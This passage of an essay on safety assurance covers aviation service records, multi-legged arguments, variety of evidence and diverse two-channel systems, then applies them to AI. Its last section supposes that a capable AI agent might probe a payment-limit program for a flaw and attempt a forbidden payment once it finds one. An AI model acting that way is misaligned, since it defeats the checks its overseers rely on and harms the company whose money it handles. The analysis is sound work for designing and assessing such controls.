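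The models' disagreements could also support a better claim than the vote does. In this test, all the models that answered agreed on 53 of the 90 runs, and they were right every time. A system that sent the other 37 runs to a person would have made no mistakes itself, although the person might have made some. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest referring disagreements to a reviewer but did not test this. The 53 successes came from at most six of the nine chemicals, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would agree on a wrong answer elsewhere.

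### How people know that jetliners are reliable

Airliners turn out to be about as safe as the calculations predict, which is surprising if engineers cannot justify the multiplication. Downer calls this the aviation paradox. His explanation is that regulators look at how similar aircraft have performed, check that the changes are unlikely to do harm, and expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old ones, even though their documents are written as if they learned how safe it is by multiplying test results.

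This works because aircraft manufacturers change their designs slowly. They waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners, even though both save fuel by reducing weight. Airlines then fly thousands of similar aircraft for many hours a day, which produces far more evidence than any test programme.

Investigators also study each accident, and manufacturers correct the faults investigators find. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, for example, investigators discovered that stress had built up at the corners of the windows, which pressure tests had not revealed. The lesson stayed useful because later airliners were similar enough to have the same problem.

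Aviation relies on redundancy to make aircraft safer and on service history to know how safe they are. A service record includes common-mode failures but, like any test, covers only failures that have had a chance to happen.

Concorde is Downer's main example of what happens without such a record. Its speed required new wings, new alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude, so earlier airliners were a poor guide to its safety. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in a fatal crash in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners and that regulators were wrong about its safety.

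Concorde's one crash in 50,000 flights is not enough to show that it was much more dangerous than other airliners. The 95% confidence interval for its true crash rate runs from about one in 9,000 flights to one in two million. Concorde may well have been much more dangerous, but its record was too short for anyone to know how safe it was.

Nuclear reactors pose the same difficulty, because there are few of them and their designs vary. Regulators therefore have to rely more on tests and models, which may share the designers' mistakes. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) reports that engineers at Fukushima used the same assumption about earthquakes to design the flood defences and to assess them.

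AI systems could build a service record quickly, since one model may handle millions of requests a day. But developers often replace a model within months, and the new one may behave differently in unintended ways. To learn from experience as airlines do, a company would have to record failures carefully and show that each new model was similar enough for the old record to apply. Running three models and taking a vote would not remove the need for that record, and replacing any one of them could change how often they fail together.

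## How much confidence do several different arguments add?

A new system has no service record, so engineers often judge it by combining several kinds of evidence, such as tests and a mathematical proof. They call this a multi-legged argument, and each kind of evidence is a leg. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) compare the legs to redundant parts, because if one leg rests on a mistake, another may still support the claim.

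### When an assumption is false

Suppose an engineer's tests would make her 90% confident in a claim if she knew they represented real use. She thinks there is a 10% chance they don't, in which case she cautiously assumes the claim is false. Her doubt is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, so she is 81% confident. More tests of the same kind would reduce the first term but not the second, so her confidence could not exceed 90%.

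Now she adds a proof, which would make her certain if its specification were right. She puts the chance of a wrong specification at 10% too. The claim can be false only if the specification is wrong and the tests have also misled her. If the two assumptions are independent, her doubt falls to 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019.

She gains less confidence if the assumptions tend to fail together. The table shows her confidence with two legs, where the second is either the proof or another set of tests with its own assumption. The figures for two sets of tests are cautious because they count two sound legs as no better than one.

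| If one assumption is false, chance that the other is too | Tests and more tests | Tests and proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 100% | 81% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the second set of tests adds nothing to the first, and the tests add nothing to the proof.

Bloomfield and Littlewood expect the assumptions to be linked. An engineer who found that her tests did not represent real use might suspect that she had misunderstood the system in other ways and written the wrong specification too. They also cite a study which found that, for more than a century, physicists overestimated how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light, even though many of them were checking one another's work.

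### A second leg that lowers confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) model an argument that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The argument has a testing leg and a proof leg. Either the specification or the oracle, which judges the test results, may be wrong. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that any program would pass a proof against a wrong specification and would pass tests judged by a wrong oracle.

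In one example, the engineer's doubt is 12% with either leg alone and 4.5% with both. This large improvement depends on the odd belief that the oracle is more likely to be wrong if the specification is right (62%) than if the specification is wrong (29%). The paper describes the link between the two possible mistakes as positive, but these probabilities imply a negative one. If the mistakes were independent and each were as likely overall as before, the same formula would give a doubt of 6.9%. With a positive link of the same strength, it would give 9.1%, so the second leg would remove only about a quarter of the doubt.

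In another example, a successful proof makes the engineer less confident.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Before seeing any evidence, this engineer thinks the specification has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being wrong. But she also thinks only about 1% of programs are perfect, so a proof will rarely succeed if the specification is right. In the model, a proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong. A successful proof is therefore about 120 times as likely with a wrong specification as with a right one, and it raises her estimate of the chance that the specification is wrong to about 1 in 26. She believes a wrong specification almost always comes with a wrong oracle, which would have passed any program, so she can no longer rely on the tests either.

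The effect comes from the cautious assumption about wrong specifications. If a program were just as unlikely to match a wrong specification as a right one, a successful proof would not make her doubt the specification. But some wrong specifications are easy to satisfy, such as a sorting specification that allows the program to return an empty list. If a proof succeeds more easily than expected, an engineer has good reason to reread the specification.

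Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold the beliefs in this example, and they leave open how often such reversals happen in practice. They searched for the opposite case, in which successful tests lower the confidence gained from a proof, but found none. In one case they found, successful tests raised confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

Bayes' rule gives a general condition for when a second piece of evidence helps. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, write it as

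P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

where C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are the two pieces of evidence. E₂ raises confidence only if it is more likely when the claim is true. It helps most when the engineer would not have expected it from E₁ alone. After 1,000 successful tests, she would expect the next 1,000 to succeed as well, so they add little. A different kind of check, such as an automated analysis of the code, may add more.

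### Varied evidence in science

Philosophers of science have a similar idea, the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence does, other things being equal. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) showed that this can fail when the instruments may be unreliable. Hartmann and Bovens developed the argument in a 2003 book.

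For example, suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a part is cracked. She has some crack detectors, each with only a 10% chance of working. A working detector is always right, while a broken one reports a crack at random 20% of the time. If one detector reports a crack twice, the probability of a crack rises to 79%. If two detectors each report a crack once, it rises to only 71%. A broken detector would rarely report a crack twice in a row, so the repeated result is evidence that the detector works.

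In this simple version, repeating a test with one instrument is better only if

r / (1 − r) < 1 − 2α

where r is the chance that an instrument works and α is the chance that a broken one gives a positive result. This requires the instrument to be more likely broken than not.

Claveau (2013) objected that unreliable sources are usually biased in one direction rather than random. Suppose a broken detector has a 20% chance of being stuck on "crack" and is otherwise stuck on "no crack". A second reading from the same detector then leaves the probability of a crack at 61%, while a reading from a second detector still raises it to 71%, so variety is better again. But Claveau also found that, among partly independent sources, more independence could still weaken the evidence if the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

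In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier later found exceptions even when the sources are probably reliable. Suppose an engine flaw produces each of two warning signs 20% of the time, independently, and each appears 2% of the time without the flaw. A monitor has an 80% chance of working, and a broken one is equally likely to be stuck on "yes" or "no". If the initial probability of the flaw is 50%, two reports of the same sign from this monitor raise it to 69%, but one report of each sign raises it to only 57%. The second figure is lower because even a flawed engine would rarely show both signs, so a monitor that reports both is probably stuck on "yes".

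Others think such exceptions matter less. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), Osimani and Landes used a different model of unreliable instruments and found that the thesis failed in considerably fewer cases. In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (2021), Landes argued that Claveau's counterexamples disappear with a better measure of how independent the sources are.

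For an engineer, the exceptions are mainly a reason to check her instruments separately. If the inspector tried her detector on one part she knew was cracked and one she knew was sound, she would have less reason to repeat a measurement just to find out whether the detector worked.

### A channel that may be perfect

The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The requirement was instead that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is much simpler and does not depend on software, so its designers might have been able to claim that it had no design faults.

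Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use this difference to avoid assuming that the two systems fail independently. Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The plant is in danger only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

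P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

If pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.01, the bound is 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

Engineers cannot usually multiply two failure probabilities like this, because a demand that is hard for A is probably hard for B too. But whether B is perfect does not depend on the demand. If A fails, the demand was probably hard, but that does not affect whether B already had a fault. The calculation even allows for an imperfect B failing every time A does.

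A claim of perfection may be easier to support than a claim of a very low failure rate. An engineer can support it with a simple design, a proof and a smaller number of tests, instead of running millions. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. If B fails even one test, however, it is not perfect, and they say the engineers must then replace the whole channel.

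The bound is an average over what B might turn out to be. In the example, there is a 99% chance that B is perfect, so the two channels never fail together, and a 1% chance that they fail together as often as once in 1,000 demands. Building many plants with the same B would not spread this risk, because B would be faulty in all of them or in none.

### Linked doubts

Nobody knows pA or pB exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the plant needed, and so doubt B as well.

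Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the developers did a good job, with pA = 0.0002 and pB = 0.002, or a poor one, with pA = 0.0018 and pB = 0.018. His average values are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the two products is 0.0000164, 64% higher than the product of the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that something is wrong with both channels, such as a shared misunderstanding of the requirements. They cautiously assume that the system then fails on every demand. The bound becomes

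C + pA × pB

If C is 0.00001, the total in the example is 0.00002. Improving both channels until pA and pB are each 0.0001 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about 0.00001. British nuclear assessors use 0.00001 as a recommended limit on claims about common causes, because they expect some doubt always to remain. The limit prevents engineers from claiming an extremely small C, but 0.00001 may still be too low to cover the causes nobody has thought of.

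Littlewood and Povyakalo proposed another method, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.0001. The chance that at least one of these claims is false is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, however the doubts are linked. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. But the method does not limit how high the failure rate could be in the other 15% of cases, so it cannot show that the average failure rate is low.

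Xingyu Zhao and colleagues later extended this work to "quasi-perfect" channels, which fail so rarely that a whole fleet would probably never have a failure. Quasi-perfection is easier to believe than perfection, and it raises the bound by no more than B's tiny chance of failure.

### Perfect at the wrong task

Littlewood and Rushby call channel B perfect if it never fails in a way that matters for safety, even if its written specification has a mistake. A proof that B meets its specification can support the claim that B is perfect only if the specification is right, so an assessor has to include the chance of a wrong specification in pB, or in C if A might share the mistake.

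On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor on the displays' data connections treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor worked as specified and triggered the reset that blanked the displays.

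A perfect program would not have helped, because the roll rate was a poor indicator of whether the data were faulty. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the word "perfect" does not suit such indicators. These indicators work better in some situations than others, so engineers should measure how reliable they are.

Flight 903 also shows the harm false alarms can do. If either of two channels can shut a system down, adding the second makes unnecessary shutdowns more likely. An unnecessary shutdown may be acceptable for a reactor but is more dangerous for an aircraft in flight.

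### Searching for doubts

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety arguments. The argument has to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. To test this, developers and reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons a step in the argument might be wrong. For instance, a reviewer might object that the tests left out bad weather. The developers then have to show that the objection is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or accept the objection as a residual doubt.

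They may accept a doubt only if its risk is small enough, given how likely it is to matter and how bad the worst result could be. Small doubts can also add up. When an automatic tool cannot decide whether some code is safe, a person may review it instead and could make a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such reviews might be acceptable but a hundred would not.

This search is probably the most useful part of the method against unlisted failures, because it rewards people for finding what the argument has missed. But developers can only answer objections that someone has thought of. They can also record a doubt they can't pin down, but if they give it a probability, they face the same difficulty as an assessor choosing C.

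The method also includes rules for calculating confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) revised these rules in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* because the earlier ones took too little account of how the parts of an argument fit together. When two legs of an argument support the same claim in different ways, the new rule multiplies the doubts together. If tests give 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and an automatic analysis gives 90%, the combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.

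They then multiply this 99.5% by the assessor's confidence that the legs are different enough. If that confidence is 90%, the result is just under 90%, which is less than the 95% the tests gave alone. This seems too harsh, because if the analysis merely repeated what the tests had shown, the engineer would still have the tests. Using 95% in those cases gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The lower figure makes sense only if a lack of diversity would also undermine the tests, as in Littlewood and Wright's example.

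When a claim depends on every part of an argument, extra parts reduce confidence in it. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a safety case by Barrett and colleagues for taking a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company had to detect any new kind of cyber attack within a day, update the safety case within five days, and then take the system offline within another day. Barrett and colleagues put their confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so confidence in the whole plan is the product of the three, about 22%.

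### Could part of an AI system be perfect?

A large language model cannot be channel B. Its developers know that it makes mistakes, so pB is 1 and the bound is no better than pA. Even a very reliable second model that checks the first has the same problem.

Small learned components are more promising if their task is precise. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions had certain properties for every input in a given range. A network like this might count as possibly perfect with respect to those properties. But nobody has an exact specification for "detect harmful requests", so no proof could show that a network does this perfectly.

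The best candidates for proof are probably the conventional programs around a model. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills, and a short program blocks any payment above £1,000. Engineers could plausibly prove that the program enforces this limit if every payment has to pass through the program and the agent cannot change it. They could not prove that it blocks every fraudulent payment, because a fraudulent invoice for £900 may look just like a real one.

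Even for the £1,000 limit, the bound pA × pB requires that the agent be no more likely to attempt a forbidden payment when the program has a flaw than when it has none. This is reasonable for reactor software, which does not look for faults in the backup. But a capable agent might look for a flaw and attempt a forbidden payment only after finding one, so it might make an attempt almost every time the program had a flaw. With pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, the engineers would then have to claim a failure probability of 0.01, the chance that the program has a flaw, instead of 0.00001.
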